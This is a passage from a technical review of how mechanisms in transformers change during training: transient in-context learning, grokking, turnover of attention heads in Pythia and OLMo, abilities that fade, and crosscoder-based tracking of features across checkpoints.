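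$$\mathcal{L} = \big(E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu_1\big)\, E_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

$$E_{\text{ICL}} = \lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2, \qquad E_{\text{CIWL}} = \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2$$

The starred vectors are the correct values. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its vectors are right. Both strategies use $b$ and $c$, which stand for the shared layer 2, so progress on either one helps the other. The vectors $a$ and $d$ stand for the two possible roles of layer 1. The last term makes these roles compete by penalising having both at once, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

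In the simulations, $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, so ICL forms first. Because the two errors multiply each other, the pull on $d$ towards its correct value is proportional to $E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu_1$. When ICL is nearly perfect, $E_{\text{ICL}}$ is close to zero, but the constant $\mu_1$, set to 0.1, leaves a weak pull on $d$. CIWL therefore forms slowly, and $E_{\text{CIWL}}$ approaches zero. The pull on $a$ is proportional to $E_{\text{CIWL}}$, so it approaches zero as well, and the competition term then drives $a$ to zero. If $\mu_1$ is zero, ICL stays, because nothing pulls on $d$ once ICL is perfect.

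The researchers designed the toy model to produce this pattern, so reproducing it is weak evidence for the model. Stronger evidence is that CIWL briefly gets worse in the simulations just as ICL forms, and the researchers then found the same small setback in the real transformer. The model also led to a successful experiment. In real training, $\mu_1$ corresponds to whatever makes ICL slightly worse than CIWL in the long run. The researchers suspected the drawings, since ICL has to match two different drawings of the same character, while CIWL matches the query to a label that never changes.

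Making the relevant drawing in the prompt identical to the query removed this handicap, and ICL then persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer model like those of 2023, but that comparison is less complete because the 12-layer model trained on ordinary data had only partly lost ICL by the end of training.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each item was one of ten states. They generated each sequence from one of a fixed set of tables giving the probability of each next state. The model can estimate these probabilities from the prompt with an induction head, or work out which memorised table the sequence came from. With more than about 94 tables but fewer than an estimated 7,000, the induction head forms first and memorisation later replaces it.

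Here layer 1 keeps attending to the previous state, while layer 2 switches from finding matches to averaging over the whole sequence. This is the reverse of the Omniglot case. Comparing the start and end of training would have shown that the model recognises memorised tables, but not that it once had an induction head.

### A general solution to linear regression

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a numerical task. Each prompt contains pairs of an input $x$, a list of eight numbers, and an output $y = t \cdot x$ plus noise. To predict the next output, the model has to infer the hidden list $t$, called the "task", from the earlier pairs. Training uses a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

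One solution is ridge regression, a standard way of estimating $t$ from noisy examples, which works for tasks the model has never seen. The other is to memorise the $M$ training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt:

$$\hat{t} = \frac{\sum_m w_m t_m}{\sum_m w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For any finite $M$, memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, but it does badly on new ones.

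With between 16 and 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the model specialised. With 362 or more, the model reached the ridge solution and stayed there. Sixteen tasks were therefore enough to bring the model close to the general solution, but it needed a few hundred to stay there. Someone who compared only the start and end of training at 64 tasks would have concluded that the model learned to memorise. Repeating the comparison for every value of $M$ would have suggested that a model needs a few hundred tasks to discover the general solution.

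Carroll and colleagues also found the detour without assuming in advance what the two solutions were. They recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 prompts and calculated the main directions in which the predictions varied. One of the top two directions lined up with the difference between ridge regression and memorisation, although the two directions together accounted for only 27.5% of the variation. Along these two directions, the runs with intermediate numbers of tasks bent towards the ridge solution before turning away.

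They explain this as a changing trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In a Bayesian analysis with $n$ samples, each solution has a cost of approximately

$$n\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $\ell$ is its loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The solution with the lower cost is favoured. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, a simple solution can win at first and a more accurate one later. If the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01 and its complexity lower by 10 (invented numbers), it wins until about 9,100 samples.

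The estimated complexity of the memorising models did rise with the number of tasks, and it passed that of ridge regression at about the number where the detour began. But gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and the formula implies that a memorising model should always replace ridge regression eventually. Carroll and colleagues couldn't explain why ridge regression lasted in the runs with many tasks.

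*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) expressed a similar trade-off as a formula with three adjustable numbers. The formula closely predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training on three kinds of task, without using their weights. It also correctly predicted that the general solution would last disproportionately longer as the number of tasks grew.

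These two studies treat the general and memorising solutions as competing. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that in linear regression the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. They analysed kernel regression, which can't build circuits because its features are fixed from the start, and found that it still generalised first and memorised later.

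The kernel method learns the simplest parts of the memorising solution first. It starts by predicting from the average training task. It then learns to multiply each example's input by its output and add up the results, which gives a rough estimate of $t$ for any task, including those outside the training set. Only the later, finer corrections depend on the particular training tasks, and they pull the estimate towards the nearest one.

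Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers. They adjusted the training tasks so that their kurtosis, one of the statistics behind those finer corrections, matched that of the Gaussian distribution from which tasks are usually drawn. The model then continued to generalise for the whole run, while a partial adjustment only delayed memorisation. Every run used 256 training tasks, so the number of tasks can't explain the difference.

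If Turnbull and Simon are right, it may be misleading to say that the transformer had a ridge-regression mechanism and then lost it, because it may have kept the rough estimate and added to it. Carroll and colleagues mostly studied the model's predictions and not its circuits, so their results don't settle this. Either way, a checkpoint from the middle of training handles new tasks that the finished model gets wrong. The argument is harder to apply to Omniglot, where researchers swapped layers and traced the switch to a visible change in what the layer-1 heads attend to. Turnbull and Simon expect their account to hold for ICL more widely, but have shown it only for linear regression.

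### The memorising solution that disappears during grokking

Grokking is the best-known older example, and the strategy that disappears is memorisation. A model that groks first fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples suddenly jumps. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 is 7. The model was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and began to generalise after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

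The finished model turns each number into a rotation around a circle and adds the rotations. To score a possible answer $c$ to $a + b$, it combines waves of the form

$$\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\Big)$$

for five values of $k$. All five waves peak at the correct answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues then measured two losses over the course of training. Restricted loss is the model's loss with only the five waves left in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples with only those waves removed. If the model relies on memorised answers, removing the waves increases its loss only slightly.

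Training had three phases. For the first 1,400 epochs the model memorised, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. From 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the rotation circuit was forming, but the loss on new examples hardly changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the memorising components disappeared and the model began to generalise. The researchers call this last phase clean-up and attribute it to weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step and so favours the solution that needs smaller ones.

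Comparing only the start and end of training would have shown that the model learned to add by rotation, with no trace of memorisation. Comparing the memorising checkpoint at epoch 1,400 with the final model would have shown one solution replacing another, but not that the new circuit took thousands of epochs to form while the old one was still there. Even with a complete record of test accuracy, nothing would have seemed to happen until the jump. Intermediate checkpoints were useful here only because the researchers knew what to measure in them.

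They knew because they had already worked out the finished circuit. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the final mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This works well for tracing the origins of that mechanism but poorly for discovering temporary ones. Restricted loss, for example, would not detect a short-lived circuit that used five other waves.

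Researchers still disagree about the role of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without it or some other form of regularisation. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) supports their account with a proof that, once a model has memorised its data, training with weight decay approximately minimises the size of the weights while keeping the loss at zero. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, while the weights were growing. Weight decay therefore seems able to drive clean-up, but models can reach the general solution without it.

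The general solution may not be permanent either. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes models that grokked and then lost the ability to generalise late in training, as Prakash and Martin had found earlier that year. As in the 2023 ICL results, the mechanism a researcher takes to be final can depend on when training stops.

### How far these results extend

Even in tiny models, the details depend on the set-up. In the two-layer Omniglot model, ICL formed with only one of the three methods Singh and colleagues tried for encoding token order. It never appeared with 1,600 characters and five drawings of each. When they added the missing blocks of neurons and used 12,800 characters with five drawings of each, ICL faded and then came back. The pattern in the main set-up was stable across random seeds, though its timing varied.

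All these experiments used synthetic tasks and models that are very small by current standards, so they can't show how common transient mechanisms are in language models. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that ordinary language might delay the loss of in-context learning, because it has many different words, most of them rare, and both properties slowed the loss in their experiments. If so, a language model could finish training before in-context learning began to fade, but only evidence from models trained on text can show whether that happens.

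The tasks also made temporary strategies easier to find, and perhaps more likely to occur. In most of them, the researchers chose data that two known strategies could handle, and they could write a test for each. Ordinary text may allow many overlapping strategies for the same prediction, and nobody has a list of them. A researcher with every checkpoint of a language model could still miss a temporary strategy by not knowing what to test for.

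## Attention heads and abilities that change during language-model pretraining

The transformers in the Omniglot and regression experiments were each trained on one artificial task, and some of them lost a whole strategy. Models trained on ordinary text also change after they have learned a task, in two ways that are easy to confuse. In turnover, the model keeps performing a function but uses different components to do it. When an ability is lost, a checkpoint from the middle of training can do something that the finished model can't. The evidence of turnover in pretraining is good, but the evidence of lost abilities is weaker and mostly concerns narrow ones.

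### A stable algorithm with changing heads

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits throughout pretraining in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four tasks that even small models can learn. One was the name task, where the model has to name "Mary" rather than "John" as the person who receives the drink. In the others, the model had to choose a pronoun that fits a person's name, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

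Once a model had learned a task, it mostly kept the ability. Only the smallest model declined markedly, on verb agreement. But individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia 160M, one head started to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which continues "11" with "12", lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as another head was gaining it.

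The researchers wanted to know whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They first worked out how the finished 160M model solves the name task:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. In the larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, help with this.
2. S-inhibition heads pass that information on, which steers the name movers away from "John".
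3. The name movers copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

For each step, they ablated the heads responsible and divided the damage by the damage from ablating every head that could have affected that step. A ratio near 100% means these heads account for nearly all of the damage. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed steady even when individual heads changed roles. The team tested every checkpoint of the 160M model after its circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models.

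This is good evidence that the model used the finished algorithm for most of training, but it can't rule out a different algorithm before that. The researchers took the three steps from the final model and applied their measures only once every type of head was present. They also caution that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, might give different results.

They compared the components in each circuit using Jaccard similarity, the number of components that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

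$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Circuits in larger models tended to be more stable by this measure. Similarity to the final circuit rose over training, with many fluctuations, and the pronoun circuit sometimes changed a lot even late in training. The researchers suspect that self-repair, in which other components compensate for a weakened one, helps keep performance steady, but they did not test this.

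### Induction heads that drop out

Xu looked for turnover more directly by following induction heads in three separately trained models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

Xu's nonsense sequences consist of A, B, filler, then A again. A head's selectivity is its attention from the final A to B, divided by the attention that other positions typically receive. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity was at least 50, and tested every head at every checkpoint. Tracing back only the heads in the finished circuit would have missed any that had dropped out.

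In Pythia 1B, five heads passed the threshold at about 6 billion tokens, when the circuit first appeared, and three passed it at the end. Only two heads were in both sets, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 2/6, or 0.33. The similarity was 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. These values stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

The models reached similar numbers in different ways. OLMo lost no induction heads, so its 0.33 reflects growth from one head to three. In OLMoE, the selectivities of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. In all three models, every head that became an attention sink remained one. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. In the two OLMo models, sinks became widespread long after the induction heads formed.

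A head can lose an attention pattern and still contribute to the task, so Xu also ablated groups of heads and measured the change in accuracy on the nonsense sequences, in percentage points.

| Heads ablated | Change when induction first appeared | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three early heads that became attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: the final induction heads | Not reported | −3.8 |
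| OLMoE: the early heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one of these, which became an attention sink | Not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: another, which became a duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| OLMoE: a head that was always a duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.2 |

The heads that became attention sinks stopped mattering. A head that became a duplicate-token head still mattered, because it had switched to another step of induction, finding the earlier A. The head in the last row supports this explanation, since it mattered even though it never showed the induction pattern. Counting heads by their attention pattern therefore overstates how much of the mechanism a model has replaced.

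Xu's ablation results come from a single training run of each model, so another run might lose and gain different heads. Only OLMoE had early induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, and nobody knows whether the cause was its design, its data or chance. The abstract gives 10 checkpoints per model, but the paper lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE. With so few, Xu could have missed heads that joined and left between checkpoints.

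Accuracy was also only about 4% to 5% at the end of training, so a loss of 3.1 points is most of the model's accuracy. But ablating a single random set of heads could also shift accuracy by several points, so Xu compared each result with four to eight random sets from the same layers. Ablating the always-duplicate head lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with an average of about 0.5 for its random controls, which is a convincing difference.

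The accuracy figures don't fully support Xu's conclusion that the ability to do induction is stable and only the heads behind it change. When induction first appeared, ablating the early heads lowered accuracy by more than 10 points in both Pythia and OLMoE, so both models must have scored above 10% then, more than twice their final score. At least on random tokens, the models seem to have become worse at induction as well as changing how they do it.

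### Heads that change jobs

During pretraining, some induction heads become function-vector heads, which are more useful for in-context learning. A common test of in-context learning is a few-shot prompt, which gives several examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and then a new country. Function-vector heads produce a compact summary of the task. If a researcher adds this summary to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model can often still do the task.

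Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave each attention head an induction score and a function-vector score. To get the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten examples, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much this helped the model give the correct answer. They scored heads at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000.

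Many of the strongest function-vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early, alongside those of ordinary induction heads, then gradually fell as their function-vector scores increased. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

A researcher who studied only finished models would probably treat induction heads and function-vector heads as unrelated. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score in 12 finished models, and in seven of the models the two groups had no heads in common. The only hint of a shared history was that function-vector heads still had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads. Finished models alone can't show whether these heads had changed function during training or had always done a little of both.

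Ablation showed that the heads' new function-vector role matters more for few-shot tasks than their earlier induction role. Accuracy fell considerably when the researchers removed function-vector heads but kept the strongest induction heads. Removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters.

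Yin and Steinhardt's results seem to conflict with those of Olsson's team, who linked in-context learning to induction heads, because the two groups measured different abilities. Olsson's team compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Whether a mechanism for "in-context learning" has persisted or disappeared therefore depends on which of these abilities the researcher means.

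Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simple mechanism that makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. That doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads that seem to switch from one mechanism to the other may do both, and their induction scores may fall only because they now divide their attention. This explanation doesn't easily account for the finding that function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal to few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing the first idea by removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop, but they did not run this experiment. The Omniglot experiments are a reason for caution about that idea, because the later strategy developed at almost the usual time when the researchers blocked the earlier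 one.

Attention heads also change roles in the recall of facts. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied how OLMo-7B completes sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They used 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens of training, plus the finished model at about 2.7 trillion. At each checkpoint, they traced which heads contributed to each token and sorted the heads by how widely they contributed. General heads contribute across whole sentences, while the most specialised heads contribute only to the answers to particular facts.

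The number of heads in use rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. The general heads were the most stable. The set of most specialised heads changed so much that its Jaccard similarity between the last checkpoint before the finished model and the finished model was only 0.2.

The change behind that figure may have been slow, because the two checkpoints are 1.9 trillion tokens apart, more than two-thirds of the training run. The definitions also inflate the figure. A head counts as specialised only if it has no broader role, so a head that starts to help with whole sentences leaves the specialised group even though it still helps with the answer. Hakimi and colleagues found that specialised heads often moved to broader roles. They did not ablate the heads, which would have taken too much compute at 40 checkpoints, and Xu's results show that a head can change its role and still matter.

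The feed-forward layers, the blocks of neurons that follow the attention heads, looked steadier. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this could be partly an effect of their method, because they treated each layer as one unit. A layer could look the same even if many neurons inside it changed roles.

### How circuits can be both consistent and changing

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons and tracked verb agreement in Pythia 1B and in ten training runs of Pythia 410M, using phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". The median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9% by step 2,000 and declined slightly to 91.7% by the end of training.

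At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the smallest group of neurons at the subject ("keys") that passed two tests. Ablating the group had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing the group's activations with those from the matching singular sentence ("The key to the cabinet") also had to produce at least half the effect of switching to the singular sentence itself.

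In Pythia 1B, this group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were also in the group at step 8,000, 20 were in it at step 50,000, and 18 were still in it at the end. The core of the circuit therefore persisted for most of training, while other neurons entered and left the group. In the 410M models, the neurons present at every checkpoint after step 8,000 made up a median of 85% of each run's smallest group.

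The attention heads were less stable than the neurons. Early in training, two heads in Pythia 1B carried information about grammatical number from "keys" to "cabinet", but a different head did this later. The neurons stayed in the circuit and switched to the new head. By the end, 18 neurons and one head accounted for most of the agreement behaviour. The heads often shifted in the 410M models too, so the turnover isn't peculiar to one training run.

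"Circuits are consistent" and "circuits turn over" can therefore both be true, because they describe different levels of the same model.

| Level | What happens after the model learns the task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Mostly steady on simple tasks | Tigges and colleagues; Yao and colleagues |
| Algorithm | Steady on the name task | Tigges and colleagues |
| Individual heads | Often change roles or drop out | Tigges and colleagues; Xu; Yin and Steinhardt; Yao and colleagues |
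| Individual neurons | A stable core on verb agreement, with others joining and leaving | Yao and colleagues |

Several studies of different models and tasks have found attention heads that change during pretraining. The evidence for a stable algorithm comes mainly from one task in one family of models, so it is too early to assume that algorithms in general are stable.

If an endpoint comparison shows that two checkpoints use different heads for a task, the model may still be using the same algorithm. But a tool that monitors or edits a particular head could stop working after further training, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

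### Copying the wrong name

The measures of algorithm stability did not cover an earlier phase of the name task. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models go through a period when they choose the wrong name more often than the right one. The 160M model's accuracy at choosing the correct "Mary" over the repeated "John" starts near 50%, falls to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rises to almost 100%. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

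The dip appeared in all nine PolyPythias runs that the researchers checked, with accuracy falling to an average of 27.7%, and it remained when they used new names and sentences. It also occurred in the 410M and 1B models.

Dahiya and Blondin suspected that the models learn to copy names before they learn to suppress the repeated one. They picked out heads that seemed to hurt performance at the low point, then tested them on separate prompts by replacing each head's output with its average output on prompts where no name is repeated. This raised the correct name's score relative to the repeated one's in all three official models, and in a fourth that they had trained themselves with a checkpoint every 50 steps.

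Because this result alone doesn't show that the heads were copying, the researchers changed which name these heads received from the first mention of "John" and left the rest of the prompt alone. The heads then pushed the model towards the substituted name, as copying heads should.

In the finished 160M model, one head lowers the repeated name's score more than any other. At the low point, the same head directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention and had almost no direct effect on that name's score. The researchers copied the finished version of this head into the early checkpoint, and did the same with the equivalent heads in the 410M and 1B models. Depending on the model, this one head produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought. The late development of suppression therefore explains much, but not all, of the problem.

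The copying heads may have remained afterwards, but for a while they were active without suppression, and this combination determined the model's answer. Comparing only the untrained and finished models would show accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 100%, but not that the model had once preferred the wrong name. The falling loss would not have revealed this either. Dahiya and Blondin found similar reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo, though they don't assume that the same heads or circuit caused them.

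### Abilities that fade

In these examples, the model still has the ability at the end of training. The Omniglot results raised the possibility that language models might lose in-context learning itself. Pythia models do not appear to lose it on few-shot tasks, at least within 300 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found that their accuracy on these tasks kept rising gradually until the end of training.

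A more specific form of in-context learning does seem to fade. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) examines structural in-context learning, which relies only on the structure of the prompt and so works even for tokens the model has learned nothing about. This ability appeared early in language-model pretraining and quickly vanished. The decline in Xu's test, which used random tokens, may be related. As a model learns more about its vocabulary, it may rely less on methods that don't depend on what words mean, though neither study shows that this is the reason. *Dual Process Learning* also describes training methods that let in-context and memorised strategies coexist in one model, so the loss isn't inevitable.

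Li and Sreedhar's *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets* reports the clearest set of lost abilities, in an 11.5-million-parameter transformer trained on simple stories with five random seeds. Most of the word associations tested appeared reliably and lasted. But on three of the eight tests of sentence structure, accuracy peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell sharply in every run. It dropped from 74% to 24% on sentence endings, from 87% to 66% on what follows words like "can" or "must", and from 89% to 64% on the order of adjectives.

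The losses appeared in all five runs, which is strong evidence that they are real for this model and this data. The explanation is less certain. The researchers traced the loss on sentence endings to the first three layers by training two more models and comparing the activations at the peak with those at the end. The effect was clear in one model (38.3 percentage points) and weaker in the other (23.3 points, with a z-score of 1.83, below the usual threshold for significance).

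Ablation then identified a different critical head in each of the two models. Some of these heads worsened performance on one test while improving it on another, which suggests that training had changed their function rather than simply damaged them. Li and Sreedhar present this as a hypothesis based on one small model and make no claim about larger ones.

A similar loss occurred in at least one much larger model. He and colleagues tested Pythia 6.9B on comparing numbers, with two answer choices. Its accuracy rose to about 0.75 between steps 128 and 2,000, then fell to 0.45 by the final checkpoint, slightly worse than guessing. The gap between the information in the model's activations and the information expressed in its answers was larger at the end of training than in the middle, so the model may have kept some of the relevant information but stopped using it in its answers. Tigges and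 colleagues saw no such decline on their task about years, so this result does not show that Pythia forgets how to compare numbers in general.

Models can also lose stored facts during training, under unusual conditions. *Linger and Lose* (2026) studies language models whose weights can take only a few values, which makes them cheaper to run. When models with 25 million parameters and three possible values per weight had many facts to learn, the amount of stored knowledge rose and then mostly collapsed. The models tended to lose people's birth dates but keep their birth cities, universities and degree subjects.

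The learning-rate schedule seems to have caused the collapse. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, but when the researchers kept it at its peak, none of their four runs collapsed. Someone with only the final checkpoint could easily have concluded that the models were too small to store the facts, when they had stored them and then lost them. The training loss rose only slightly at the collapse, so it was of little use as a warning sign.

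### Becoming less like human readers

Language models also lose some of their resemblance to human readers. People read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict, so psychologists use language models to estimate how surprising each word is:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Researchers measure how well a language model matches people by how much adding its surprisal values to a simple statistical model improves predictions of human reading times. Earlier work found that this match peaks in Pythia models after about 2 billion training tokens and then worsens, even as the models get better at predicting text.

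Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, doubted that 2 billion tokens was special. At about the same point, Pythia rapidly develops induction heads and heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. To test whether the peak depends on the token count or on these heads, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changed the number of tokens at which the heads appeared. In three of the four collections of reading data, the peak moved with the heads, over a range of three orders of magnitude. The exception, MECO, has known errors, but the researchers aren't sure that these explain the difference.

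The timing shows only that the two events coincide, so Aoyama and Wilcox tested for a causal link in two ways. They first ablated heads one at a time in five models to see whether removing the specialised heads would restore the match. This seemed to work in Pythia 70M at 2 billion tokens for one set of reading data, where removing stronger induction heads generally improved the match more. But the pattern was not consistent across models, checkpoints and datasets. More than half of the checkpoints showed no significant relationship, the relationship generally ran in opposite directions in GPT-2 and Pythia, and no result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The specialised heads don't appear to cause the decline directly.

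The second test changed the training itself. The researchers added a penalty to the loss of two-layer GPT-2 models:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in R(i)} \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$, and $R(i)$ is the set of words grammatically linked to word $i$. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more strongly training discourages attention to these words. A similar penalty discouraged the copying pattern of induction heads.

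Models trained with the grammar penalty tended to match human readers better at the end of training than ordinary models did. On one dataset, the match kept improving under the stronger penalty, while the ordinary model's match declined after the transition. The copying penalty gave mixed results, and in many cases the penalties reduced the decline without preventing it. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the transition changes what the model learns afterwards, and that this later learning makes it less like human readers.

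This is better evidence of cause than the timing alone, but the penalties had other effects. Models with the grammar penalty did worse on a test of grammar, and those with the copying penalty did worse at using earlier text. The penalties may have kept the models closer to an early stage of training, when the match with human readers is better anyway. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare these models with others that are equally weak for an unrelated reason.

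## Features tracked across many pretraining checkpoints

Researchers can find the same attention head or neuron at every checkpoint because it has a fixed place in the model. But a feature's direction in the activations can change during training, so to track a feature, they must first decide what makes it the same one from one checkpoint to the next. Their main tool is a crosscoder trained on many checkpoints at once. They find that most features last once they have formed, although how much a feature matters to a particular task is less stable.

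### From two checkpoints to many

If researchers fit a separate sparse dictionary to each checkpoint, feature 500 in one dictionary does not correspond to feature 500 in the next. They can try to match the features afterwards, but He and colleagues warn that this is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided the problem by extending the two-model crosscoder to $T$ checkpoints. One encoder combines the activations from all of them into a single list of feature activations:

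$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} E^t a^t(x) + b\Big)$$

Here $a^t(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $t$, $E^t$ is that checkpoint's encoder matrix, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. As in the two-model case, each checkpoint has its own decoder, which gives feature $i$ a direction $d_i^t$ at checkpoint $t$.

The loss is also the same as in the two-model version, except that the penalty on a feature's contribution at each checkpoint, $f_i(x)\lVert d_i^t\rVert$, levels off as the contribution grows. The total penalty is therefore close to a count of the checkpoints where the feature is active, and $d_i^t$ shrinks almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations.

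The lengths $\lVert d_i^1\rVert, \dots, \lVert d_i^T\rVert$, known as decoder norms, track the feature's strength over training. The angle between $d_i^s$ and $d_i^t$ shows how far the feature's direction has rotated between two checkpoints. The pattern of text that activates the feature stays constant, so it can change direction completely and keep its index $i$.

### How long features last

Ge's team fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, with 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random weights at step 0, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later points.

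Feature directions changed at about the same time. A typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards. It then rotated more slowly, and its direction at the end of training still resembled its direction soon after step 1,000. A method that identified features by direction would therefore count almost every feature that spans step 1,000 as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

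The researchers defined a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. Most features that formed during training in Pythia 160M had lifetimes above 60% of the checkpoints. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints the crosscoder used.

| Steps | Checkpoints used | Share of the 32 | Share of the training run covered |
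|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 512 | 11 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 to 9,000 | 9 | 28% | 6% |
| 14,000 to 34,000 | 4 | 13% | 14% |
| 47,000 to 143,000 | 8 | 25% | 67% |

Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end can be present at no more than 21, or 66%. To score above 60%, it can be missing from only one of those 21. The finding is therefore much stronger for features that formed around step 1,000 than it seems from the 60% figure alone.

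A feature can last for most of training and still have a low score. One that forms at step 47,000 and stays until the end is present for two-thirds of training but scores 25%. One that forms at step 1,000 and disappears after step 34,000 scores 41%, although it lasts for less than a quarter of training. Lifetimes measured in tokens would be easier to compare.

### Features that matter for only part of training

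A strong feature may have nothing to do with the task a researcher cares about. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured how much each feature affects a model's grammar. They used prompts such as "The octopi", where the correct next word is "have" and the wrong one is "has", and calculated

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

A feature's indirect effect at a checkpoint is the amount by which $m$ rises when its activation is set to zero. A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model choose the correct word. The researchers estimated these effects from gradients, because ablating every feature separately would take too long. The relative indirect effect is the checkpoint's share of the total:

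$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

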